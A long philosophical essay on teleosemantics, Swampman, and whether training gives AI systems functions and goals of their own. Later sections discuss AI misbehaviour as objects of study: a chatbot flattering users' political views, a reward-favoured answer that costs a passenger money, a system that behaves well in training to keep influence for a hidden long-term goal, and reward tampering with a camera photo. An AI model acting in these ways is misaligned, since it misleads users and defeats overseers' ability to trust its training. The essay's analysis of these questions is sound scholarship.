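Appealing to functions removes the circularity, but a function may still not be enough to give anything meaning. In the earlier example of an imaginary plant, a chemical signal closes the leaves before a frost. Millikan can explain how this plant differs from a heart. One part of the plant produces the signal, another part responds to it, and the response was useful only when a frost followed. The signal therefore means that a frost is coming, and it is false on a mild night. A heart can fail to pump,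 but there is no condition that its pumping was supposed to correspond to.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory also requires a system that represents to produce its outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this requirement, but one that also responds to changes in light just about does. Probably nothing in nature fixes exactly how much robustness is enough, and a teleosemanticist can accept borderline cases.

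Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that no such addition is enough, because teleosemantics explains only a relation between an organism and the world that falls short of real content. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2022) responds by distinguishing two requirements in this objection. Contentful states must be able to be true or false, and they must be intensional, which roughly means that states about the same object can differ in content, as beliefs about Hesperus and Phosphorus do. The plant's signal seems to meet the first requirement. The second is harder for it to meet, but most teleosemanticists are trying to explain only what a state refers to and what would make it true.

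There is also a question about the words "supposed to". Selection is a series of events, and it isn't obvious how events could set a standard. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, separates three kinds of standard:

- A prescriptive standard gives someone a reason to act. Selection cannot supply this. Human knuckles may have evolved for hitting, but that is no reason to hit anybody.
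- A weak standard is just a way of sorting things into correct and incorrect, as when some people consider it incorrect to wear socks with sandals. Any theory that gives beliefs truth conditions supplies one, with or without selection.
- A standard of design concerns what something is for, as a tennis racquet's handle is for holding. Papineau thinks that for our mental abilities, only selection can supply this.

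Teleosemanticists generally claim only the last kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their norms as descriptive. When we say that Joe's gland is malfunctioning, we are comparing what it does with what glands of its type were selected for doing. It doesn't follow that anyone ought to repair it. A virus protein that fails to get into a cell has also malfunctioned, even though we don't want it to succeed.

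This is enough for goals to have satisfaction conditions. A burglar's desire to open a safe is unfulfilled while the safe stays shut, whether or not the burglar ought to open it. Anyone who thinks that content involves real obligations, such as a duty to believe only what is true, will find selection inadequate, but they must show that the obligation is part of having a belief and not a further fact about how believers should behave.

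### If success defines truth, can truth explain success?

Peter Godfrey-Smith briefly stated a second charge of circularity in 1996, and Shea developed it in 2007. They argue that teleosemantics makes content useless for explaining why people succeed. This charge is easy to confuse with the first, which is that functions presuppose content.

Suppose that John wants a beer, goes to the fridge and gets one. Part of the explanation is that he truly believed there was beer in the fridge. But according to teleosemantics, his belief has that content because beliefs of its kind led to success when there was beer in the fridge. Explaining his success by the truth of his belief then resembles the explanation in a comedy by Molière, where a student of medicine says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, sets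 out the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. Teleosemantics explains true belief by successful behaviour.
2. If successful behaviour explains true belief, true belief cannot explain successful behaviour.
3. True belief does help to explain successful behaviour.
4. Therefore, teleosemantics is false.

Shea allows that mentioning John's true belief is informative, since it rules out explanations such as luck or a friend who fetched the beer. But he thinks it only places John's success in a pattern of similar successes without explaining the pattern.

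His solution was to add a condition that does not mention success. In what he called infotel-semantics, a representation R has the content C only if R carries information about C, and only if this helps to explain why the system evolved. R carries this information if, for some common natural reason and within some region,

chance(C | R) > chance(C | not R).

C is more likely when R occurs than when it doesn't. Shea argued that, because this is a fact about correlation, true representation no longer simply means representation that leads to success.

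Artiga doubts that such a weak condition can explain so much. Male fireflies of one species respond to flashes from females of their own species, but a predatory species imitates the flashes and eats the males that come. When a male sees a flash, his resulting brain state raises the probability that a mate is present and also the probability that a predator is, so it carries information both about the condition for success and about something that would prevent it. Artiga also points out that true and false representations of the same type carry the same information, because the information depends on the statistics of the type. Carrying that information therefore cannot distinguish the successes from the failures.

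Shea could answer that he wanted to explain why an animal succeeds as often as it does. A correlation between the state and food explains why a rat that acts on the state usually gets fed, though it cannot explain why one push of the flap succeeded and the next failed.

Artiga's other criticism is more damaging. A bee may dance to signal nectar 235 metres away in a direction that no bee has signalled before. If there is no nectar there, that dance has never correlated with nectar at that place, so by Shea's definition it has no content. But the dance seems to be simply false. To allow for this, Shea would have to apply his condition to the rule behind the dances, as Millikan does, rather than to each dance.

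Artiga then defends standard teleosemantics by rejecting step 2. The successes that give John's belief its content are all in the past, while the success we want to explain is in the present. Biologists make a similar distinction between being an adaptation and being adaptive. An elephant's tusks are an adaptation because they helped its ancestors, but they may no longer be adaptive now that poachers kill elephants for ivory. Saying that a trait helps an animal because it is adaptive explains very little, but calling the trait an adaptation leaves open whether it helps today.

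He adds that content depends on much more than success, including a producer and a consumer that evolved to cooperate. A new bee dance that turns out to be true is also the bee's achievement, not just a repetition of what worked before.

Shea anticipated the point about the past and replied that moving the successes there makes the explanation no more substantial. He is right that past successes do not put a beer in John's hand. But a true belief consists of a belief with a certain content and the fact that makes it true. Here that fact is that there is beer in the fridge, which helps explain how John got one. From the history we can tell which of the many facts about John's kitchen his belief was relying on. So the argument fails, although it shows that ascribing a true belief only partly explains a success, and that we still need to know how John's brain keeps track of his beer.

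### Swampman

Both of Artiga's main points depend on history, but many philosophers think that what someone is thinking now doesn't depend on history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy walks out, talks about philosophy and greets Davidson's friends. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so its parts have no selected functions. According to teleosemantics, it therefore has no beliefs or desires, and doesn't want to get out of the water even if it heads for a dry bank.

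Part of this result is unobjectionable. Swampman cannot remember Davidson's wedding, because he wasn't there. But most people find it hard to believe that he has no thoughts even about the mud he is standing in. The difficulty increases if he is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and seeming is already a form of intentionality. Dretske avoided this by denying that Swampman would be conscious at all, which is consistent but means giving up a second intuition to dismiss the first.

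He also tried to weaken the intuition directly by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old car, with a needle on the dashboard that does not move as the tank empties. It would be wrong to call the fuel gauge broken, because nobody designed it and nothing selected it, so there is nothing it was supposed to do. This is persuasive about the gauge but less so about Swampman, because a gauge's readings mean nothing to the gauge, and people do not think that their own thoughts depend on a maker in the same way.

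In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau accepts that Swampman represents nothing, but says the case is "not even the start of an objection". He compares representation to water. People first recognised water by its look and taste, and scientists later found that it is H₂O. An imaginary liquid with the same look and taste but a different composition would not be water. Similarly, Swampman has the outward signs of representation but lacks the underlying nature that all real cases share, which is a history of selection.

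Peter Schulte replied that being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, whereas Swampman's history cannot explain how he behaves, since he behaves just like a man with a different history. Papineau answers that the nature of a kind has to explain why certain features occur together across all its members. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, can swoop and have large mouths for their size, because selection shaped each of them to catch insects in flight. He argues that representing systems are also alike in that they have producers and consumers, can recognise the same thing from different angles, and are adjusted by learning. These features arose together many times in unrelated animals, and selection is the common cause.

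Papineau acknowledges that his answer depends on there being no actual Swampmen. He accepts that if the world were full of swamp creatures, scientists could not have concluded that selection is the nature of representation. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, tries to make the objection without a fictitious creature, and Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, discusses what, if anything, philosophers of science can learn from such thought experiments. Papineau also concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today, and that theories that leave it out can be productive. If so, someone predicting what a system will do may not need to ask whether it belongs to Papineau's natural kind.

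The cleaning robot could have a swamp counterpart. Suppose a power surge fills a blank robot's memory with random values that happen to match the trained robot's settings exactly. The two robots would clean any room in the same way, but if goals require selection or learning, only the trained one could have the goal of a clean floor.

Anyone who finds this absurd can drop the appeal to history. The original version of success semantics made no such appeal, and some recent versions of teleosemantics define functions by what currently contributes to an organism's flourishing. Both treat Swampman as an ordinary thinker. But failure is harder to explain without history. If a kidney's function depends on what it can do now, then the failed kidneys of someone on dialysis do not have the function of filtering blood, so we cannot say that they are failing at it. A defender could appeal to what kidneys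 usually do, but Swampman's kidneys are the only ones of their lineage, and it is unclear why the performance of unrelated organs should set the standard for them.

### Demski's choice

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski reached a similar choice from a more general version of the theory. In his *Teleosemantics!*, a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately. That process can be evolution, but it does not have to be.

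People often compare a belief to a map and the world to the territory. But a map seems to need a reader, whose own beliefs give it meaning, and those beliefs would need another reader. Demski was looking for a way out of this regress. In his view, the map is about the territory because the process improves the match between them by changing the map. He thinks a map isn't simply about whatever it matches best, because some matches are accidental and a map can be about something it matches badly. A blindfolded man in Paris who thinks he is in London could have a detailed map of his surroundings that is entirely wrong. It also isn't enough for the map to carry information about the territory, because the territory carries just as much information about the map.

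Demski's definition therefore suits beliefs, which are like the detective's list, better than goals, which are like the customer's. To extend it to goals, we would have to say that a state is a goal if a process selected it for changing the world in a certain way, which is close to Papineau's account of desire.

A reader's question about Swampman led Demski to separate two meanings of "optimized". Something is historically optimized if an optimizing process produced it. It is structurally optimized if it looks like the product of such a process, meaning we can predict many of its features by assuming it is good at some task. Swampman's thoughts are structurally but not historically optimized to fit his surroundings.

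Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* uses gas to illustrate the problem with each option. Atoms of gas move through so many arrangements, in so many places, that somewhere they must briefly spell out "1+1=2". If meaning depends on history, the pattern is meaningless, but so are Swampman's first thoughts. If it depends on structure, Swampman is thinking, but the pattern is also a true statement of arithmetic. One might object that treating gas as a source of messages generally leads to bad predictions. Demski replies that it would predict this patch of gas very well at this moment, though he isn't sure that we should consider cases one at a time.

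He regards the choice as largely open and suggests a way to make the historical option less harsh. Swampman's brain would start correcting his thoughts as soon as he looked around, so they would soon have a history of optimization even if the first ones did not. The gas disperses before anything can correct it. This seems an improvement, because Swampman's thoughts would be empty for minutes rather than for life. But it requires that a brain with no functions can already count as correcting something. Whether a change is a correction depends on what the thought was supposed to match, and at the start it was not supposed to match anything.

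A commenter on the post proposed keeping structure and adding Millikan's producer and consumer. This deals with the gas, which has neither, while Swampman has a working version of both. But the same commenter saw a new problem. In Millikan's theory, history determines which consumer a signal is for and what that consumer is supposed to achieve. Without history, several systems may respond to the same signal in ways that are useful for different things, and we have no reason to choose one of them.

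### Functions that keep a system going

Some biologists and philosophers look for a present standard in how living things maintain themselves. A heart circulates oxygen, which keeps the rest of the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. On this view, pumping is the heart's function because the heart would not continue to exist without it, so Swampman's heart has this function within moments of the lightning strike.

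To illustrate how such a system could begin, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon imagines a molecular system that he calls an autogen. It combines two chemical processes. In one, molecules speed up each other's formation. In the other, a by-product of those reactions assembles itself into a shell. Alone, the first process would stop when its molecules drifted apart, and the second would stop when it ran out of material. In an autogen, the reactions supply material for the shell, and the shell keeps the molecules close. If the shell breaks open near fresh raw materials, the reactions restart and another shell forms. Deacon thinks a very simple kind of purpose already exists here, because each process preserves the conditions for the other.

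The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that self-production alone is not enough of a standard, because an organism either continues to exist or it doesn't, and this does not explain how its situation could get worse while it is still alive. He therefore adds adaptivity, an organism's ability to register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and to turn back. For example, a bacterium may swim away from poison before the poison kills it.

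Self-maintenance accounts explain why it matters to the organism itself whether its parts work. Selection does not explain this, because it favours whatever spreads, even if it harms the individual. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and dies soon afterwards. Its urge to spawn has an obvious selected function but does nothing to maintain the salmon. Such cases are also the main objection to grounding goals in self-maintenance, since people too want many things that do not keep them alive. A defender has to widen the system that maintains itself, perhaps to a family or a way of life, but then it is less clear where that system ends.

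On this view, the cleaning robot's best candidate for a goal is reaching its charger before the battery runs out. Cleaning the floor uses up the battery. Cleaning arguably helps the robot survive, because its owners would throw away a robot that didn't clean, but in that case the owners are maintaining the robot for their own purposes.

### What is it for?

*Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* records a discussion between three alignment researchers, Ramana, Steve and John, about whether a thing's function depends on its history. Ramana begins with Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why", which are how something came to be there and what it is for. He thinks evolution answers only the first question. A heart that formed in a swamp would still pump, and he wants to know what about the heart as it is now gives it the function of pumping.

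Steve agrees that swamp hearts are a problem for the selected-effect account, but he doubts that present structure is enough to determine function. If someone uses a hammer only as a doorstop, he thinks there is no deep fact about whether it still has the function of driving in nails. Ramana replies that the hammer always had both functions, because its shape makes it good for both. But a hammer would also be good for breaking a window or weighing down a corpse, and if it has every function it could usefully serve, it can hardly ever fail to do what it is for.

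John suggests a stricter test. A pile of driftwood whose pieces fit together into a perfect sphere is far more likely to result from someone choosing the pieces than from chance. Even if it washed up by accident, he would say the pile has the function of fitting together. Steve asks what happens as the pieces drift apart, and John answers that the function fades as chance becomes a better explanation. He proposes measuring this by how briefly one can describe the pile, which makes functions depend on how well a certain kind of description works.

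Steve's most important remaining worry is that a pile can look as if someone had optimized it without being supposed to fit together. If one piece were slightly too long, we could describe the pile as a failed sphere or as a perfect example of a slightly different shape, and the wood itself gives us no reason to prefer the first description.

A commenter on the dialogue adds that an item has a function only within certain conditions. A heart is supposed to pump within a fairly narrow range of temperatures and blood chemistry, and a hammer that falls into a machine and jams the gears does not acquire the function of jamming gears. These conditions are difficult to find by examining the hammer. On the selected-effect account, they are the conditions in which items of that type were selected. If the same is true of the cleaning robot, they are the conditions in its training rooms, none of which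 had a low sofa.

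## Whether training gives an AI system functions and goals of its own

If functions come from selection and training is a kind of selection, an AI system could have functions that nobody intended. Whether training counts as selection depends on how it changes the system.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes an invented credit-scoring program called SmartCredit. It has ten layers of 128 simple units, and each of the roughly 150,000 connections between them has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects another. The programmers have records of millions of past customers, along with the credit score that a human assessor gave each one. They repeatedly run a customer's data through the network, measure how far its score is from the assessor's, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

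The usual method is gradient descent, which makes each adjustment by the rule

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of weights, L(θ) is the error, and ∇L(θ) gives how steeply the error rises as each weight increases. The small number η sets the size of the step. If the slope for one weight is 2 and η is 0.001, the step lowers that weight by 0.002.

### Whether this is selection

Natural selection favoured good hearts because animals with worse hearts also existed and left fewer offspring. SmartCredit was not selected from a population like this. The alternatives to it were networks with slightly different weights, and training uses calculus to work out how they would have performed, so nobody ever runs them. This is a difficulty for the selected-effect account, which says that an item's function is something earlier items of its type actually did, because networks that never ran did nothing.

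But selection also explains why a useful arrangement lasts, and the effects that explain this actually occur. Suppose some of SmartCredit's units come to respond to missed payments. Later adjustments preserve and strengthen this response because it reduces the error on thousands of cases. The process is more like the conditioning of Dretske's rat than the evolution of hearts. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that training more clearly involves learning than selection, but they count it as selection through learning. In the 2023 version of their paper, they pointed out that some prominent theories of content require only learning.

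Reinforcement learning fits the biological pattern better, because the system tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The cleaning robot sometimes turns left and sometimes right from the same spot, so the competing actions actually occur. With either method, only some parts of a network acquire functions. A unit that never affected the error is left over from the random starting weights. Some patterns persist only because they accompany useful ones, as a heart's thump accompanies its pumping.

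It is harder to say which effect training selects for. SmartCredit's training adjusts the network based only on how far its score is from a human assessor's. If the assessors marked people down for living in a certain district, units that detect the district will persist alongside units that detect missed payments. Cappelen and Dever imagine a rejected customer, Lucie, who asks what makes her score of 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The training history seems to be part of the answer, since different training data could have turned the same network into a program for estimating political affiliation. But training kept whatever made the network agree with the assessors, and that usually also made it track who was creditworthy. The history is therefore consistent with the score being about creditworthiness or about how the assessors would score her.

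### How a language model's states could be about the world

In function-based theories, an inner state has content only if it carries information about something in the world and its history of selection gives it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions.

The condition about information is easier to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard of it from others. Similarly, people write about a world that they perceive and act in, so a model that learns from their text has an indirect connection to that world. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers gave the language model GPT-3 some colour words with the numerical codes computers use for those colours. It then did well at producing codes for other colour words, which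 suggests that its states for colour words are related to one another much as the colours are.

This correspondence does not by itself make those states about colours, because one can map almost any two collections of things onto each other. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) adds that a correspondence can ground content only if the model uses it to perform a task successfully. A street plan that happened to match the veins of a leaf would not be about the leaf, because nobody uses the plan to navigate the leaf.

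The condition about functions is harder to meet for a model that learns only from text. In pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, its success depends on how well it predicts the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this prediction its proximate function. They argue that by predicting tokens, the model can also perform ultimate functions that depend on the world, such as describing things accurately.

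Their main argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose judges read pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and less falsehood. An algorithm then makes the chosen answers more probable and the others less so. The states that persist will have carried information about the world and so helped the model give true answers. They thereby acquire the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent when they lead the model to say something false. They can have this function even if the model is not especially accurate, just as a beaver's tail splash can have the function of warning of danger even if most splashes are false alarms.

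Grindrod (2024) objected that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning determined whether a model has intentionality, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content is different from performing impressively, and that many simple organisms have states with content. The reply is fair, but their view implies something that some people will find as strange as Swampman. Two models could have identical weights even though one went through pre-training and fine-tuning and the other reached those weights by luck in pre-training alone. On their view, states that were about the world only because of fine-tuning would be about it in the first model but not in the second.

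They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone is sometimes enough. There are far more descriptions of situations than situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising phrases. Their best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It developed states that encode whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed the state for one square, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board.

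The experiment shows that the model uses these states. It is less clear that they are about anything outside the text, because the list of moves so far fully determines the position on an Othello board, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated fact about that list. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves treat games as a special case, because games have fixed rules and a definite set of pieces and positions, while most text does not.

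A prompt might also give a model a function. When GPT-3 received colour words and codes as examples, the standard for success at its task depended on colours. Its weights didn't change, but there is evidence that some models carry out something like gradient descent while processing a prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model could acquire a function in this way for as long as it is processing the prompt. This is the least secure of their arguments, because the model gets no feedback on its answer, so it's hard to see what would cause a state to be retained because it succeeded.

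They also deny that a body or a camera is necessary or sufficient. In a robot called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for the robot to carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. Engineers trained later systems such as RT-2 on physical tasks, so some of those systems' states persisted because they helped the robot do something. On this view, the cleaning robot is a good candidate for having states about the world because the results of its movements shaped its weights.

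### Truth and the beliefs of raters

In the example about factual accuracy, judges choose the truer answer, but real judges can choose only the one they think is truer. Suppose most of them believe that bulls hate the colour red and prefer answers that say so. Training then strengthens the states that lead the model to say it. If the function of those states is to carry information about bulls, the model is wrong about bulls, but if their function is to carry information about what people believe, the model is right about what people believe.

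*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, favours the second description. It holds that a pre-trained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs. It also holds that a model can have some competence about the world, including understanding, without having states directed at the world.

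Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters usually believe what they do because it is true, so a model does well with them by tracking the facts. But a model that tracked the raters' beliefs would do at least as well, even on questions about bulls. The facts affect its training only through those beliefs, much as the clean floor affected the robot's training only through the sensor. Some kinds of training use no raters. If a model writes a program and a computer runs it on test cases, nobody's opinion affects the result, although a faulty program can still pass the tests.

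### Functions from designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues against looking to the history of training for an AI system's functions. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from an item's causal history.) AI systems are artefacts, which people make and use for purposes, so a system has a "deployment function" to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company provides for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it learned only to predict tokens.

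On this account, a network's inner parts can have functions even though engineers don't know what most of them do. The abstract gives the example of ancient Roman concrete, which survives in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans could not have known this, but forming those structures was still the minerals' function, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. Likewise, if a group of units helps a chatbot answer questions correctly by carrying information about dates, carrying that information is the group's function.

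Deployment functions allow for error, since units that fail to make their usual contribution are malfunctioning. According to the abstract, these functions also suit the work of interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks. These researchers usually want to know why a model does well or badly at the job people now give it, which may have little to do with what its training favoured.

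Suppose that a chatbot has learned to work out users' political opinions and tell them what they would like to hear. The units that detect those opinions do not help it answer questions correctly, so they have no deployment function and, if representation depends on deployment function, they represent nothing. But anyone investigating the flattery would want to say that they represent the user's opinions. A theory based on training allows this if flattery earned the chatbot better ratings. A defender of deployment functions could answer that the company deploys the chatbot to please its users, but that will not be true of every company.

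The account also implies that selling the cleaning robot to the laboratory could change what its inner states represent, which is hard to believe when its weights stay the same.

### What this does to the circularity objection

Appealing to deployment functions avoids a circle but starts the same regress as the engineer's appeal to what her company wanted. On this account, a chatbot's content is derived from the intentions of its designers and users, much as a road sign's content is derived from people's intentions, and another theory has to explain those intentions.

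Training might seem to be in the same position, since people wrote the text and chose the objective. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces grounding to what people do with language in the world, and treats any reference a language model achieves as derivative. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model's connection to the world runs through people, but they distinguish how a state got its content from whether it has content without an interpreter. In the terms used earlier, the model's content would not be original, but it could be intrinsic. For the circularity objection, this makes language models poor examples of content arising from nothing, even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right.

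*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes a gap that would remain even without human authors. Selection can give a state content only in a system where other parts already use that state in an organised way. In a language model, engineers connected the layers so that later ones use the output of earlier ones. One can describe this arrangement without mentioning content, so the explanation is not circular, but it assumes the organisation that natural selection had to produce in animals.

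### Six objectives in one chatbot

People often speak of a language model's objective as if it had only one. Suppose a railway company runs a chatbot that can answer questions and book tickets. At least six things might count as its objective, and they could ground different things:

| Objective | In the railway chatbot | What it could ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | In pre-training, it predicted the next token in a vast collection of text | States about language, and perhaps about the world where tracking the world helps prediction |
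| Human preference ratings | Raters chose the better of two answers | States that track the facts, or what raters believe and like |
| Task reward | It earned a point for each correct booking in a simulated ticket office | A goal of making correct bookings, or of getting whatever triggered the point |
| The developer's written intentions | A document describes an honest and helpful assistant | A deployment function, and a learned goal only if the document affects training |
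| The prompt | A passenger asks for the cheapest ticket to Leeds | A temporary goal whose content comes from the passenger |
| The character | It presents itself as Robin, a cheerful clerk who loves trains | Goals within a story, unless the same states also guide what the system does |

A chatbot can give an answer that its training rewards but that doesn't do what the user asked. For example, a passenger might ask for the cheapest way to Leeds, which is to buy two tickets and change at York. If raters preferred short answers during training, the chatbot might recommend a single, more expensive ticket. We need to know which objective was the chatbot's own before we can say that it pursued that objective badly.

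The character is the strangest item on the list because its wants may be only fictional. A detective in a novel wants to catch the murderer although the paper and ink want nothing, and Robin's love of trains might be similar. Unlike a novel, though, the system buys tickets. If the states that produce Robin's friendly remarks also determine which tickets the system buys, then what Robin wants affects passengers, and calling Robin fictional no longer settles whether the system wants the same things.

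It may also be unclear what has the goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that many systems now combine language models with memory, tools and the ability to act, and ask whether content belongs to the model, to a planning component or to the whole system. The passenger's request for a cheap ticket might be stored only in a file that the model rereads at each step.

### Butlin on reinforcement learning

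Having states about the world is different from having goals. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces agents with goals, while supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct answers, does not. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs for particular inputs, which is enough for agency by Dretske's criteria. Butlin thinks they differ in what makes an output good.

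SmartCredit's training compares each score with an assessor's score and then moves on to the next customer. It is unaffected by whether a low score drives someone into bankruptcy. The cleaning robot's output, by contrast, affects what it observes next. The robot may have to drive round a table to reach a dirty corner, which brings no improvement for a few seconds. Reinforcement learning can still strengthen the detour because it led to a better total over the session. So the robot's movements acquire the function of bringing about later outcomes, and this gives the robot something to aim at. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin goes further and argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons.

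On Butlin's criterion, next-token prediction alone does not produce an agent, because the model's guesses during training do not affect the text that follows. Training a model to book tickets over many steps does produce one. Preference tuning is harder to classify. Some methods reward answers that the model writes itself, and each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Other methods train the model on pairs of existing answers. Both kinds can produce similar chatbots, so the criterion might count one chatbot as an agent and not the other, even though they behave alike. Such cases are to be expected on any view that makes functions depend on history.

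The argument supports the claim that reinforcement learning can give a system goals, but it doesn't establish which ones. The robot's detour left the corner clean and the sensor quiet, so either result could have been the robot's goal.

### Why the training objective need not be the learned goal

A system does not necessarily aim at what its training rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, explains why by considering a network that has itself become an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans for one that does well by an objective represented inside it. The paper calls this the mesa-objective and the training objective the base objective. Training selects networks only by their performance on the training examples. If two mesa-objectives lead to the same performance there, the base objective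 gives no reason to expect one over the other.

Training can be compared to natural selection. Hearts spread because they led to more descendants, but their function is to pump blood. In training, lower error or higher reward takes the place of more descendants. The function of a particular state is what it contributes to that result, which might be detecting dirt or finding the way round a table.

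Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), makes the point by looking at what reward does in a common form of reinforcement learning. After the robot takes an action, training changes its weights by a rule such as

θ_new = θ + ηA∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observing s, and A is how much better things went afterwards than usual. The last part of the formula gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more probable. The reward affects only A, which determines how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

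The robot therefore need not observe or represent the reward. If it turned left because some of its states responded to dirt, a good result strengthens the connection between those states and the turn. Turner concludes that reinforcement learning does not by default produce systems that want reward, and that we should think of reward as shaping a system rather than as the system's goal.

This is a good argument against inferring a system's goal from its reward function, but it doesn't show that a trained system will never have reward as a goal. A language model is trained on a lot of text about how people train language models, so it may be able to predict how its answers will score. If reasoning about the score leads to better-scoring answers, training will strengthen that reasoning too.

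Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris develop this idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). In their model, a pattern of thought gains influence when it causes behaviour that leads training to favour that pattern. A system that wants reward could therefore do very well. So could one with an unrelated long-term goal that behaves well in training to keep its influence afterwards, or one with a jumble of separate drives that happen to add up to good behaviour. Since all of them can score equally well, we have to ask which is easier for training to reach. For the same reason, the selected-effect account has to consider which states produced the behaviour and what each contributed, as well as the final score.

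### How anything could learn a final value

*Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) also presents an argument that no system could acquire a new ultimate goal by learning. It starts with the chess program AlphaZero, which learned to value its queen by playing against itself. AlphaZero values the queen only as a means to winning, and will sacrifice her if that wins the game. Winning is its final value, which it does not pursue for the sake of anything else.

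Learning requires feedback, and feedback requires a standard for how well the system is doing. If a system changed a supposedly final value because of such feedback, it would be treating that value as a means of meeting the standard. The standard would then be its real final value, and the system would not have learned it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues similarly that a reinforcement learning system's final value is always its fixed reward function, and that the system learns only better estimates of what leads to reward.

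Petersen answers that a system can learn a final value if the value starts out vague enough. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine has the goal of realising whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The goal never changes, but the machine can learn a lot about what it involves. The same may be true of people. Dickens's Scrooge gives up hoarding money and begins to spread good cheer. We can say that he acquired a new final value, or that he always wanted to be happy and found out what that required. Petersen is willing to call either one learning a value, because either way Scrooge has made an obscure aim more specific.

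Petersen sees that this could be circular, because beliefs would help to specify the final value, yet the system forms its beliefs to serve that value. He answers that neither has to come first. Somebody who wants grapes that are out of reach may look for a ladder or stop wanting grapes, depending on which change fits better with everything else they think and want. He compares this to planning the tables at a wedding, where each pair of guests gets a score for how well they get on and the host looks for the arrangement with the highest total, without fixing any guest's place in advance.

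This explains how values can change for reasons, but not how a system gets its first ones. Petersen agrees that a system cannot seek coherence for its own sake. It must already have some wants.

Training may offer a simpler way out of the original puzzle. Petersen assumes that learning uses a measure of error inside the system, but the cleaning robot's reward function is part of the engineers' software. The robot need not have wanted a good score before training gave it a goal, just as our ancestors did not have to want descendants before selection gave them a desire for food. This also explains part of the disagreement between Bostrom and Turner. Bostrom's claim applies to a system that contains its reward function and consults it when planning, while Turner's applies to the cleaning robot, which does neither.

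Petersen also proposes a way to influence which goal a system ends up with. A machine rewarded only for seeing paperclips could tape a photograph of them to its camera. If its reward also required the feel of wire passing through its feeder and the sound of clips landing on a pile, it would be more plausible that its goal was to make paperclips. He thinks many simple rewards could combine in this way into one complex goal, but he warns that nobody knows how to combine them and that with a very powerful system there might be no second attempt. The cleaning robot's engineers could add a camera and a scale that weighs the dust in its bag. Parking under the sofa would no longer be enough, but a robot that wanted all three instruments to give the right readings would have done just as well in training as one that wanted a clean floor.

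## Goals as what an interpreter attributes

Theories based on functions ground the cleaning robot's goal in its history, whereas interpretationists hold that the robot has whatever beliefs and goals the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. On this view, if two interpretations are equally good, no further fact makes one of them correct. Dennett developed the best-known version of this view, and several AI researchers have tried to turn it into something they can measure.

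### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance calculates the robot's movements from its parts and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the robot works as its designers intended, so if the manual says that it reverses when something presses its bumper, they predict that it will reverse when it hits a chair. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the robot as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If it wants a clean floor and has noticed dirt behind the table, it will drive round the table. This prediction still works if somebody moves the table, whereas someone taking the physical stance would have to redo the calculation.

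*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay for AI safety researchers, explains how Dennett thinks we should decide which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. We assume it believes the truths that it has had a chance to learn and that matter to its interests. For example, if some people are discussing AI in a pub while a football match is on television, those who care only about AI will probably learn more about the conversation than about the score. We start with the desires nearly everyone has, such as those for food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add desires for whatever the person thinks will help to satisfy them. We assume perfect rationality at first, then make allowances where the person falls short of it.

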